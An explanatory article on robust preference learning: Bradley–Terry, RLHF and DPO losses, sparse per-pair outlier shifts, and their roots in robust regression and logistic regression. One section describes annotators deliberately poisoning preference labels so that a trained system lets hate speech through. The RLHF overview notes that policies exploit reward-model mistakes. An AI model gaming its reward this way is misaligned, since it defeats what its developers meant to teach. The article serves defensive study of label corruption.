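# Learning from corrupted preference labels with sparse outlier models

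## How models learn from preference labels, and what a wrong label does

In preference learning, a model learns from comparisons. A person picks the better of two options, and the choice becomes a training label. Developers train language models this way, and robotics researchers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. The standard methods treat every label as true, but some are false. A sparse outlier model is one way to handle false labels. It gives each labelled comparison an extra parameter that can account for a wrong label, and it penalises nonzero values so that most of these parameters stay at zero.

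### From a comparison to a loss

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two options and a label recording which one an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only this choice, as one bit, and not the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the warning or the greater length.

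In robotics, the two options are stretches of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair, and some mistakes are inevitable at that pace.

Learning from such bits takes a rule that connects them to a quantity. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every option has a reward r, a number nobody observes, and that the probability of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

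P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle. Adding ten to every reward leaves the differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

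Now let m, the margin, be the model's reward for the option labelled as preferred minus its reward for the other one. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. The probability of the recorded label is σ(m), and maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, comes down to minimising the sum over all pairs of

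−log σ(m).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two options. Statisticians studied logistic regression with wrong labels long before anyone trained a language model on preferences, so their work is useful here.

There are two common ways to use this loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model, a function that gives each option a score. For text, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then train a policy (the language model or robot controller they want to improve) to earn high scores, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes well-rewarded outputs more probable while limiting how far each update can move the policy. With language models, a further penalty keeps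 the policy close to a reference model, because a policy that strays too far tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The other way skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy with the best balance between reward and closeness to the reference model reveals the reward it is optimal for:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

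Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the weight on staying close to it. The term Z(x) is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels. With y⁺ for the response labelled as preferred and y⁻ for the other, the margin becomes

m = β ( log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

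and the loss is again −log σ(m). This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In RLHF a false label distorts the reward model, which then misleads the policy. In DPO the false label acts on the language model itself.

### The pull of a pair

How strongly does one pair push the model towards its label? The answer is the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin. Since the derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)),

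d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

The size of this derivative, σ(−m), is the pull of the pair.

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Pull, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The pairs whose labels most contradict the model's current reward estimates get the most weight in the gradient. This is desirable when the labels are correct, because those pairs can correct the model the most. Rafailov and colleagues annotate this term in their gradient "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and they report that their method can make the language model degenerate without it.

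But the formula does not distinguish a wrong estimate from a wrong label. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that a model gives a false label more weight when it has correctly learned to rank the other response higher. Suppose 21 annotators compare the same two responses, and 20 of them label the pair correctly. Once the margin of the true labels reaches 3, the margin of the false one is −3, and its weight of 0.95 cancels the 20 true labels' weights of about 0.05 each. Learning stops there, though the margin would have kept growing without the false label.

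Liang and colleagues also analyze a whole dataset in which every label has the same probability η of being reversed. If the true probability of preferring A is P, the best fit to the noisy labels is P + (1 − 2P)η. For example, if P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the fitted probability is 0.74, and the corresponding reward difference falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. As long as η is below one half, the fitted probabilities move closer to one half but no preference changes direction.

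That result assumes unlimited data and a model free to fit every pair. Wrong labels seem to do more harm in experiments. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two established algorithms for learning robot behaviour from preferences, using simulated annotators whose faults they could set. Both algorithms did fairly well on correct labels but often did poorly once the annotators could give wrong ones. For language models, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the quality of DPO falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows.

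### Four ways a label goes wrong

The simplest kind of wrong label is a random flip. The annotator presses the wrong key or stops paying attention, and this is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. One of the simulated annotators in *B-Pref* reverses each preference with probability 0.1. Christiano and colleagues had already made a similar assumption in their reward model, which included a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate however clear the case is, whereas under σ(m) the probability of an error approaches zero as the difference grows.

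Their adjustment changes the probability of a label to 0.9σ(m) + 0.05. Differentiating the new loss gives a pull of 0.44 at m = −3, down from 0.95, and 0.04 at m = −6. Even a fixed allowance for error therefore removes most of the pull from the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. However, somebody has to choose the error rate in advance, and it is the same for every pair.

Slips on near-ties are different because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for them. If two responses differ by 0.5 in reward, annotators will pick the worse one 38% of the time, and −log σ(m) is the correct loss for such data. These slips are also very hard to detect afterwards. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal judge who knows the true rewards, sees one annotation, and initially thinks the label is equally likely to be flipped or sound. Even this judge errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where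 d is the true reward difference. The error rate is 5% at a difference of 3 and 38% at 0.5.

Some near-ties have no right answer because both responses are equally good, or equally bad, and the interface forces a choice. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) puts such pairs in a separate category from clean and flipped ones, and training should not push the model strongly in either direction on them. *B-Pref* provides some support for this. On a hard walking task with a four-legged robot, a simulated annotator who could declare a tie was more useful than one who always gave the correct strict preference.

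Systematic bias is more dangerous, because the errors all push in the same direction. Cho and colleagues name length and confident wording as superficial cues that sway labels. Another simulated annotator in *B-Pref* is short-sighted. It discounts each step of a clip by a factor of 0.9 for every step that follows it, so a step twenty before the end counts 12% as much as the final one. This annotator will prefer a robot that stumbles early and finishes well to one that does the reverse.

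A model can learn a bias like this as if it were the preference. If the fitted reward comes to include length, for example, the margins of the biased labels turn positive, their influence on the fit shrinks, and they then look just like clean data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a general formula that lets the flip probability depend on the pair. Suppose the true probability of preferring A is again 0.9, but 60% of labels on pairs of this sort are flipped. Then only 42% of the recorded labels favour A, and the reward difference that minimises the DPO loss moves from 2.2 to −0.3. The fitted preference now wrongly favours B, and more data of the same kind will only confirm the error.

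*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels were flipped depending on response length, so that shorter answers appeared better. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO at predicting preferences on test data. The paper's own method did best, so its lead deserves some caution. Dr.DPO's poor result is easier to believe, because the method corrects every pair in the same way, and the errors here were in one particular kind of pair.

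The last case is deliberate falsification. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) gives the example of content moderation, where a malicious annotator marks hate speech or misinformation as desirable and the trained system learns to let it through. Such an annotator's errors need not follow any probability distribution. The annotator can pick the clearest pairs, where a false label has the most effect on the model, and several annotators working together can produce errors as consistent as those caused by bias. Bukharin and colleagues therefore treat the corruption of each label as a fixed, arbitrary number instead of a random one, which they describe as generally the harder setting.

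### One shift per pair

That number is the heart of the sparse outlier idea. Pair i gets its own shift, δᵢ, and the probability of its label becomes σ(mᵢ + δᵢ). A shift of zero gives back the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For a pair at margin −3, a shift of 5 cuts the pull from 0.95 to 0.12, because the shift now accounts for most of what the rewards could not explain. Left free, the shifts would explain every label in the dataset and the rewards would have nothing left to learn, so each unit of shift costs λ, the penalty weight. Fitting then means minimising, over the rewards and the shifts together,

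Σᵢ [ −log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ| ].

The sum of the absolute values |δᵢ| is the ℓ1 norm of the shifts, and "sparse" means that most of the shifts end up exactly zero. Statisticians had used such shifts in regression for years before Bukharin and colleagues applied them to reward learning in a method called R³M.

This approach assumes that few labels are wrong. A model with a free parameter for every pair can fit any set of labels, so the rewards are constrained only because most of those parameters must be zero. It is unclear whether real data meet this assumption, since Liang and colleagues cite studies with 20% to 40% noise.

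If the assumption is about the number of wrong labels, it is natural to penalise the number of flagged pairs, meaning pairs with a non-zero shift. Statisticians call this count the ℓ0 norm. It is hard to minimise because each shift adds 0 to the count if it is zero and 1 otherwise, whatever its size, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. An exact solution generally means searching over which pairs to flag, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten pairs from a thousand.

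The absolute value is the closest convex substitute for the count because, between −1 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. If the reward is linear in its features, the whole objective is then convex in the rewards and shifts together, so any local minimum is a global one. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reward is a neural network, but finding the best shift for one pair with the network held fixed is still an easy one-variable problem.

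The absolute-value penalty can keep a shift at exactly zero because it has a kink there. Raising a pair's shift from zero lowers the loss at a rate equal to the pair's pull and adds λ per unit to the penalty, so the shift stays at zero unless the pull is greater than λ. The square δ² is also convex, but it would give every pair some shift because its slope at zero is zero. With λ = 0.9 and the absolute-value penalty, the pair at −3 in the table above gets a shift, and the pairs at 0 and 3 do not. Lowering λ flags more pairs.

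The ℓ1 penalty limits how much a shift can reduce a flagged pair's pull on the model. The penalty adds λ for every unit of shift, so a shift stops growing when the remaining pull has fallen to λ. With λ = 0.9, the flagged pair at −3 still pulls at 0.9, hardly less than before. A fixed penalty per flagged pair would instead let the shift grow until the pair dropped out of the fit. Luo and colleagues criticise R³M for the bias that the ℓ1 penalty introduces. Their own method replaces the shift with a reliability weight for each pair and uses a penalty that levels off, so the model can reverse a strongly contradicted label for a finite penalty.

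## Linear regression with one shift per observation

A flagged example still pulls on the fit with strength λ. Linear regression makes it easiest to see how much harm this pull can do, because the formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

In regression, a data point, or case, consists of a numeric response yᵢ and p inputs xᵢ. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimise the sum of ½rᵢ², where rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ is the residual. The derivative of ½r² is r, so the pull of a case equals the size of its residual and has no upper limit. A single response typed with three extra zeros can therefore outweigh the rest of the dataset, whereas the pull of a preference pair never exceeds 1.

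### Where the formulation comes from

Part of the idea comes from signal processing. *Robust wavelet denoising* (Sardy, Tseng and Bruce, 2001) is about recovering signals from noisy data that contain outliers. Wavelets are short, localised waves, and a few of them are often enough to describe a signal well. *Robust Estimation and Wavelet Thresholding in Partial Linear Models* (Gannaz, 2006) uses this sparsity to model data in which the response depends linearly on some inputs and also on an unknown function of time. A wavelet transform turns that function into a list of coefficients, most of them near zero, and the few large ones act as outliers in the linear part of the model. The algebra is the same as for corrupted data, although here the outliers are real signal.

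McCann and Welsch (2007), in *Robust variable selection using least angle regression and elemental set sampling*, applied the idea to bad data by adding one column to the table of inputs for each case, with a 1 in that case's row and 0 everywhere else. Each added column's coefficient affects only that case. A standard algorithm that selects inputs one at a time could then pick out suspicious cases the same way it picked useful inputs.

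The fullest study is by She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*. They begin with the usual test for a single outlier, which fits the regression without case i and measures how far yᵢ falls from the prediction, in units of its standard error. A common cut-off is 2.5. Mathematically, this is the same as giving case i a parameter of its own and testing whether that parameter is zero. Since nobody knows beforehand which cases to suspect, She and Owen give a parameter to all of them:

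y = Xβ + δ + ε.

Here X is the table of inputs, ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and δ holds the shifts, for which She and Owen write γ. As with preference pairs, unpenalised shifts could fit any dataset perfectly, so the fit adds the ℓ1 penalty and minimises, over β and δ together,

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − δᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |δᵢ|.

### Alternating between coefficients and shifts

She and Owen minimise this by repeating two easy steps.

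1. Hold the shifts fixed and regress y − δ on X by ordinary least squares.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed, compute the residuals, and choose the best shift for each case separately.

The second step minimises ½(r − δ)² + λ|δ| over δ for each residual r. For positive δ, the derivative is δ − r + λ, which is zero at δ = r − λ. This value is positive only if r > λ. Negative residuals work the same way with the signs reversed. The shift is therefore zero when r is between −λ and λ, and otherwise it is r moved λ closer to zero. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding.

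To illustrate the two steps, suppose the data are 9, 10, 11, 10 and 30, the model is a single constant, and λ = 2. The least-squares estimate is then the average of y − δ, and the shifts δ start at zero.

| Round | Constant | Shifts after soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | −3, −2, −1, −2, 14 |
| 2 | 12.80 | −1.8, −0.8, 0, −0.8, 15.2 |
| 3 | 11.64 | −0.64, 0, 0, 0, 16.36 |
| 4 | 10.86 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 17.14 |
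| Limit | 10.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 17.5 |

In the first round every case gets a shift, because the 30 has pulled the average up to 14, which fits none of the cases. As the last shift grows, the constant falls back towards the good values and their shifts disappear. The objective is convex, so the starting point doesn't matter, and She and Owen prove that the procedure converges. It also takes little computation, because the computer factorises X once at the start and each round then takes a number of operations proportional to np.

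### The same estimate as Huber's

The shifts can be eliminated from the objective, since the best value of each one is a known function of its residual. If |r| ≤ λ, the shift is zero and the case costs ½r². If |r| > λ, the shift takes up |r| − λ and leaves a residual of size λ, so the cost is

½λ² + λ(|r| − λ) = λ|r| − ½λ².

This is Huber's loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 for data with outliers. It is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. In the example above, the value 30 has a residual of 19.5 after the fit. Its shift is 17.5, and the remaining residual of 2 contributes ½ × 2² = 2 to the loss. The penalty adds 2 × 17.5 = 35, for a total of 37. Huber's formula also gives 2 × 19.5 − ½ × 2² = 37. The value 9 has a residual of −1.5 and gets no shift, so its loss is 1.125 in both calculations.

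Gannaz proved the equivalence for a fixed noise level, and She and Owen extended it to the case where the noise level is estimated at the same time. For estimating β, the ℓ1-penalised shift model is therefore equivalent to an older method. The shifts also identify suspected outliers, which are the cases on the linear part of the loss. The choice of penalty is essential, because a squared penalty would give the same coefficients as an ordinary regression without shifts. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) shows that the squared penalty turns the loss for a residual r into λr²/(1 + λ), which multiplies every case's squared loss by the same constant.

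Huber's loss caps the pull of each observation at λ. In the example, the true centre of the good values is 10, but the estimate is 10.5 because the four good values must balance the 30's upward pull of 2. A larger outlier would not increase the error, so the estimate would still be 10.5 if the 30 were 30 million.

### The Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data

She and Owen found that the ℓ1 version fails badly on harder problems. Their main example is an artificial dataset of 75 cases that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published in 1984 to test methods for finding outliers. Cases 1 to 10 are outliers, each with a true shift of 10. Cases 11 to 14 are good, but their inputs are extreme.

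The leverage of case i, hᵢ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how extreme the case's inputs are. It equals the change in the least-squares prediction for case i when yᵢ increases by one unit. If a case has a leverage of 0.9 and an error adds 10 to its response, its prediction rises by 9 and its residual by only 1. A large error at a high-leverage point can therefore leave a small residual.

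She and Owen allowed for this in setting the penalty weight. Their starting point was σ√(2 log n), a classical threshold that pure noise rarely exceeds, and which comes to 2.9σ for 75 cases. They multiplied it by √(1 − hᵢ), so that a case with a leverage of 0.9 needs only about a third of the usual residual to get a shift. They also took σ from a robust fit, so that the outliers could not inflate it. These are the estimated shifts:

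| Cases | True shift | ℓ1 penalty (soft thresholding) | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 0 | 9.7 to 10.8 |
| 11–14 | 0 | −9.7 to −7.6 | 0 |
| 15–75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ℓ1 version flagged all four good extreme cases (11 to 14) and none of the ten outliers (1 to 10). She and Owen traced the solution over the relevant range of the penalty weight λ and concluded that the good extreme cases were sure to be flagged whatever its value, and that the outliers were "very likely" to be missed. They add that the ℓ1 technique "hardly works for any benchmark dataset" in the literature on outlier detection.

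This example shows two well-known problems, masking and swamping. In masking, several outliers hide one another. Removing any one of the ten outliers and refitting doesn't expose it, because the other nine keep the fit in the wrong place. In swamping, outliers make good cases look bad. The estimated shifts suggest that this happened here because the fit passes near the ten outliers, leaving the four good cases almost 10 units below it. Masking usually does more damage, because an undetected outlier can distort the coefficients badly, while wrongly setting aside a good case often makes the estimates only somewhat less precise.

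The least-squares residuals offer another explanation for the failure. They equal (I − H)(δ + ε), where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix that turns responses into predictions. Finding the outliers is therefore a regression of the residuals on the columns of I − H, with the shifts δ as coefficients. When outliers have high leverage, their columns can be strongly correlated with those of good observations, and ℓ1 penalties are known to choose the wrong columns in such situations.

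### Why the breakdown point is zero

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is zero for Huber's method in regression, and therefore also for the ℓ1 version.

The reason lies in the equation that the fitted coefficients satisfy,

Σᵢ ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0,

where ψ(r) is the residual cut off at λ and −λ. The cap applies to the residual but not to the input that multiplies it. Take 100 good cases that all have input 1 and response 1, and fit a line through the origin with λ = 0.5. The slope is 1. Now add one bad case with input 1,000 and response −3,000. The slope drops to about −3. At that slope the bad case has a residual of −0.05 and no shift, while every one of the good cases has a residual of about 4 and gets flagged. The good cases can contribute at most 0.5 each to the sum, or 50 altogether, and the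 bad case can contribute up to 500. Changing its response to −3 million would move the slope to about −3,000.

Adding good cases would give only limited protection, because a more extreme input would outweigh them too. McCann (2006), in *Robust Model Selection and Outlier Detection in Linear Regression*, illustrates the same weakness in ordinary least squares by moving one point along the horizontal axis from 3 to 25 and then to 50. The fitted line flattens each time, and moving the point far enough would make the line arbitrarily close to flat. Huber's loss does not fix this, because it limits only the vertical part of the error. By contrast, in the example with five numbers, every case has the same input, and about half of the data must be bad to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

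She and Owen cite Rousseeuw and Leroy's 1987 book for the more general claim that a convex criterion is incompatible with robustness. The slope of a convex loss can't decrease in size as the residual grows, so an extreme input can always multiply it into a large effect on the fit. A robust method needs a loss whose slope decreases in size for very large residuals.

### When the ℓ1 version works

One can defend the ℓ1 version on the grounds that a zero breakdown point describes the worst case, which requires extreme inputs. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) describes the contamination model behind most of robust statistics, in which each case comes from the clean distribution with a probability above one half, and otherwise from a second distribution about which the statistician assumes nothing. A bad case can then have any inputs as well as any response. In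 many applications, though, only the responses are in doubt, and the inputs have a reasonable spread.

The theoretical results are much more favorable under those conditions. *Out-of-sample error estimation for M-estimators with convex penalty* (Bellec, 2020) considers normally distributed inputs and noise that is independent of them, where an adversary may choose the distribution of the corrupted noise terms. One setting combines Huber's loss with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients. If few coefficients are non-zero and few responses are corrupted, Bellec can accurately estimate the fitted model's error on new data, even when there are more coefficients than observations. Other work proves how fast the error of such estimators shrinks as the amount of data grows.

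The independence between noise and inputs matters here. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) tests the ℓ1 version in three simulated settings. It performs well when the shifts are random and unrelated to the inputs, but its slope estimates are significantly biased in the two settings where the shifts are correlated with the inputs. The bias arises because each flagged case still adds its input times λ or −λ to the sum in the equation for the coefficients. These terms tend to cancel if their signs are unrelated to the inputs, but they add up if large inputs usually go with positive shifts.

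Preference data satisfy half of the defender's condition, because an annotator can corrupt the label of a pair but not the two responses in it. The other half, that wrong labels are unrelated to the content of the responses, is less certain, and a bias towards longer answers violates it.

Convexity also has practical benefits that matter more as models grow. The method does not need a good starting point, and repeated runs with the same data and λ give the same fit, apart from ties. Protecting against high-leverage outliers means giving up some of these benefits. For example, McCann and Welsch (2007) handled errors in the responses with added columns, but for leverage outliers they had to run the selection on many small samples of cases, hoping that some would be free of outliers.

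### What the nonconvex methods cost

Hard thresholding changes only the second step of the algorithm. A residual below λ still gets no shift, but a residual above λ gets a shift equal to the full residual, so that case no longer affects the estimated coefficients. The corresponding penalty can be the ℓ0 penalty, which adds a fixed ½λ² for each flagged case. On the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data, the algorithm with this change found all ten outliers and flagged no clean cases, and its coefficients matched those from least squares on the 65 clean cases.

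The algorithm can go wrong on the five numbers from before. If it again starts from the average, 14, with λ = 2, the residuals are −5, −4, −3, −4 and 16. All exceed the threshold in absolute value, so every shift absorbs its residual completely and every adjusted value becomes 14. The next average is then 14 again, and the algorithm stops with all five cases flagged and a total cost of 10. If it starts from the median, 10, only the 30 has a residual above 2. The algorithm flags it, settles on a constant of 10, and reaches a cost of 3. Both endpoints are stable, and nothing in the procedure indicates that the first is worse.

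She and Owen therefore recommend starting from a fit that is already robust, such as least trimmed squares, which minimises the squared residuals of only the best-fitting part of the data. Hard thresholding succeeded on the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data even when all shifts started at zero, but She and Owen warn that "it would not be reasonable to expect this will always hold".

Hard thresholding can work very well when it begins with a good starting fit. She and Owen compared it with four established robust methods on simulated data with 1,000 cases, 15 inputs and up to 200 outliers at a single extreme point. In the hardest setting, with 200 outliers at the most extreme point, hard thresholding missed 0.4% of the outliers on average and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the good cases. The MM-estimator, a popular robust method that used the same starting fit, missed 96% of the outliers, and least trimmed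 squares missed practically all of them. With only 10 outliers at the same point, the differences were small. Hard thresholding missed 0.8%, the MM-estimator 3.4% and least trimmed squares 1.4%. These are the inventors' own simulations, and all the outliers had the same shift, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to messier data.

Cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, is hard to use here because a large prediction error on a left-out case may mean either that the coefficients are poor or that the case is an outlier. She and Owen instead use the regression with I − H, which no longer contains β, and choose λ with a criterion that adds a penalty for each flagged case. This works if the proportion of outliers isn't too large, and they limit the search to fits that flag at most half of the data.

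Hard thresholding is also all-or-nothing, which suits gross errors better than mild ones. For mild errors, She and Owen suggest giving a flagged case a shift of r/(1 + η), so that it keeps a small part of its influence on the fit. They tried this on measurements of sugar solutions, with 125 samples and 700 inputs, and penalised the coefficients in the same way. The fit kept 15 inputs and flagged one sample, and its squared error on test data was about 39% lower than that of an earlier Bayesian analysis. But the earlier analysis had used only 160 of the inputs, so the treatment of outliers may not account for all of the improvement.

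Computing time is hardest to avoid in the starting fit. In She and Owen's timings with 1,000 cases, hard thresholding itself ran about ten times as fast as the standard algorithm for such losses. But the computing time of the most robust starting fits grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, and She and Owen already call 15 coefficients large. For bigger problems they use a faster procedure by Peña and Yohai, though its breakdown point is not well established. Later rounds may not repair a bad starting fit. A neural reward model has millions of coefficients or more, so the most robust starting fits are infeasible, and the obvious place to begin is an ordinary fit to the noisy labels.

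## Mislabelled classification data

Classification resembles preference learning more closely than regression does, because a class label, unlike a numeric response, can only be right or wrong. The main difference is that each classification example is a single item with a yes-or-no label instead of a pair of options.

*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013), a Stanford master's report supervised by Christopher Manning, applies She and Owen's shifts to mislabelled classification data. Tibshirani was concerned with cheap training data for language processing, which often comes from online crowdworkers or programs that label text automatically. She cites an inspection of one automatically labelled collection that found 31% of the positive labels were false.

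### Shifts as extra features

Ordinary logistic regression gives example i a probability σ(θᵀxᵢ) of being positive, where xᵢ holds its features and θ the weights. Tibshirani adds a shift δᵢ (written γ in the original), which makes the probability σ(θᵀxᵢ + δᵢ), and includes the usual penalty λ|δᵢ| for each example. A clearly positive example mislabelled as negative would get a negative shift.

No new algorithm is necessary, because the extra columns that McCann and Welsch used in regression work here too. Placed next to the table of features X, they form an n × n identity matrix:

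X′ = [X | Iₙ], θ′ = (θ, δ).

Row i of X′ multiplied by θ′ gives θᵀxᵢ + δᵢ. The problem is therefore logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on some of the weights, which standard software can fit.

The same rewriting shows that the objective is convex. The second derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is never negative, so the loss is convex in z. Because z is linear in the weights and shifts, the loss is also convex in them, as are the absolute values in the penalty.

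If the ordinary weights also carry an ℓ1 penalty, with its own strength κ, the software may accept only one penalty strength for all features. Tibshirani gets round this by filling the added columns with κ/λ instead of 1. A shift of δ then requires a weight of δλ/κ on such a column, and the penalty on that weight is κ × |δ|λ/κ = λ|δ|, as intended.

At prediction time, the classifier ignores the shifts and labels a new example positive if σ(θᵀx) is above one half. Each shift accounts for possible mislabelling of one training example, so it doesn't apply to a new example, whose true class depends only on its features.

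### Choosing λ when the validation labels are wrong too

She and Owen avoided cross-validation because an outlier among the left-out cases can dominate the prediction error. Classification accuracy is less sensitive to such errors, since a wrong validation label can add at most one mistake. Tibshirani cross-validated as usual because she found in simulations that errors in the validation data largely did not interfere with the choice of λ.

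A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose every validation label has the same probability η of being flipped, and a model's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

When 20% of binary labels are flipped at random (η = 0.2), models with true accuracies of 90% and 95% have measured accuracies of 74% and 77%. The gap shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. This ranking is less reliable when the errors are one-sided. Suppose 30% of the true negatives are labelled positive and all the true positives are labelled correctly. A mistake on a true negative then lowers the measured accuracy, on average, only 0.4 times as much as a mistake on a true positive, which favours models that predict "positive" too often.

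Knowing the noise level can help in choosing λ. For example, if at most 15% of the labels are likely to be wrong, Tibshirani suggests considering only values of λ that give non-zero shifts to at most 15% of the examples. For her large text datasets, she first chose the penalty on the ordinary weights using standard logistic regression, then kept it fixed while choosing λ. She notes that this may have given the standard model an unfair advantage.

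### Simulations, tissue samples and names

In the main simulations, each example had 10 features drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, all with a true weight of 2. The training, validation and test sets had 500 examples each, and only the test labels were clean.

| Negatives flipped | Positives flipped | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 96.56% | 96.60% |
| 10% | 0% | 93.48% | 93.58% |
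| 20% | 0% | 87.49% | 89.22% |
| 30% | 0% | 80.40% | 84.15% |
| 30% | 10% | 84.16% | 86.63% |

The shifts did not reduce accuracy on clean data, where almost all of them were zero. They helped more as the noise increased, but even at 30% noise they recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Flipping some positive labels as well made both models more accurate, presumably because errors in opposite directions partly cancel instead of all moving the boundary the same way.

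When Tibshirani drew the features from a normal distribution instead, the improvement fell by as much as one percentage point. A normal distribution puts more of the examples, and therefore more of the wrong labels, near the boundary between the classes, where logistic regression already tolerates errors. The shifts help most when the wrong labels are on examples far from that boundary.

A second test used 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. Biologists suspect that nine samples have the wrong label because of contamination. The model gave non-zero shifts to seven of the nine suspected samples and no others, and every shift had the right sign. Some earlier methods had also flagged samples that nobody suspected. A method by Bootkrajang and Kabán, which estimates how often labels flip, did as well as the shift model, but its objective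 is not convex and they had to train it 20 times.

The larger tests involved recognising people's names in text. For training, Tibshirani used Wikipedia articles that five crowdworkers had annotated with little quality control. He kept only the labels of one worker, who disagreed with the majority about as often as the average worker did. This worker missed 7.5% of the words that the majority marked as names and wrongly marked 0.4% of the others. The test data were news articles that researchers had annotated by hand. In the results below, precision is the share of predicted names that are correct, recall is the share of true names found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The flipping model is Bootkrajang and Kabán's, with one flip probability for each class.

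| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.99 | 85.87 | 81.19 |
| Flipping model | 76.62 | 86.28 | 81.17 |
| Shifts | 77.04 | 90.47 | 83.22 |

Nearly all of the gain is in recall, which fits the worker's habit of missing names. The test set has 3,149 name words, so a gain of 4.6 points in recall means the model identifies about 145 more of them.

Cross-validation chose λ = 0.1 here. A word's shift becomes non-zero whenever its pull exceeds λ, so this value flags every word whose recorded label has a probability below 90% under the weights alone. Many of those labels may well be right. With λ this low, the shifts serve more to cap each word's pull than to identify errors.

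In a further experiment, a rule-based program called MUSE labelled the training text. It missed 37% of the names, which made about 4% of all labels wrong. Ordinary cross-validation failed this time because it gave a λ so large that nearly every shift was zero. Tibshirani therefore limited the search to values that flagged about 4% of the examples, a figure she knew from the official labels. F1 rose from 77.12 to 78.06, half the improvement of the previous experiment.

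She suspects that the errors were too similar to one another. If a name is missing from MUSE's word lists, the program may mislabel it every time, leaving the classifier little evidence of the error. This repetition could also explain why cross-validation failed, since the validation data contain the same mistakes and a model that has learned them is scored as correct.

### Where other methods do better

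The flipping model did no better than standard logistic regression on the text data because its estimated flip probabilities always converged to zero, which makes the two models identical. Tibshirani attributes this to the huge number of features. The Wikipedia data had 393,633 features for 224,002 words, so the model could fit a wrong label more easily by changing a few weights than by changing a flip probability. A flip probability affects the whole class, whereas a shift affects only its own word.

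An appendix compares the methods under four kinds of simulated error. It also includes in the comparison a filter that discards any training example whose label differs from that of one of its nearest neighbours. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Simulated data | Standard | Filter | Flipping model | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of negatives flipped, uniform features | 79.55 | 87.00 | 87.14 | 81.11 |
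| 30% of negatives flipped, normal features | 79.15 | 86.59 | 85.00 | 80.58 |
| All negatives in one region flipped | 87.11 | 87.11 | 91.15 | 91.65 |
| Classes that do not follow the logistic model | 85.95 | 92.87 | 90.28 | 94.10 |

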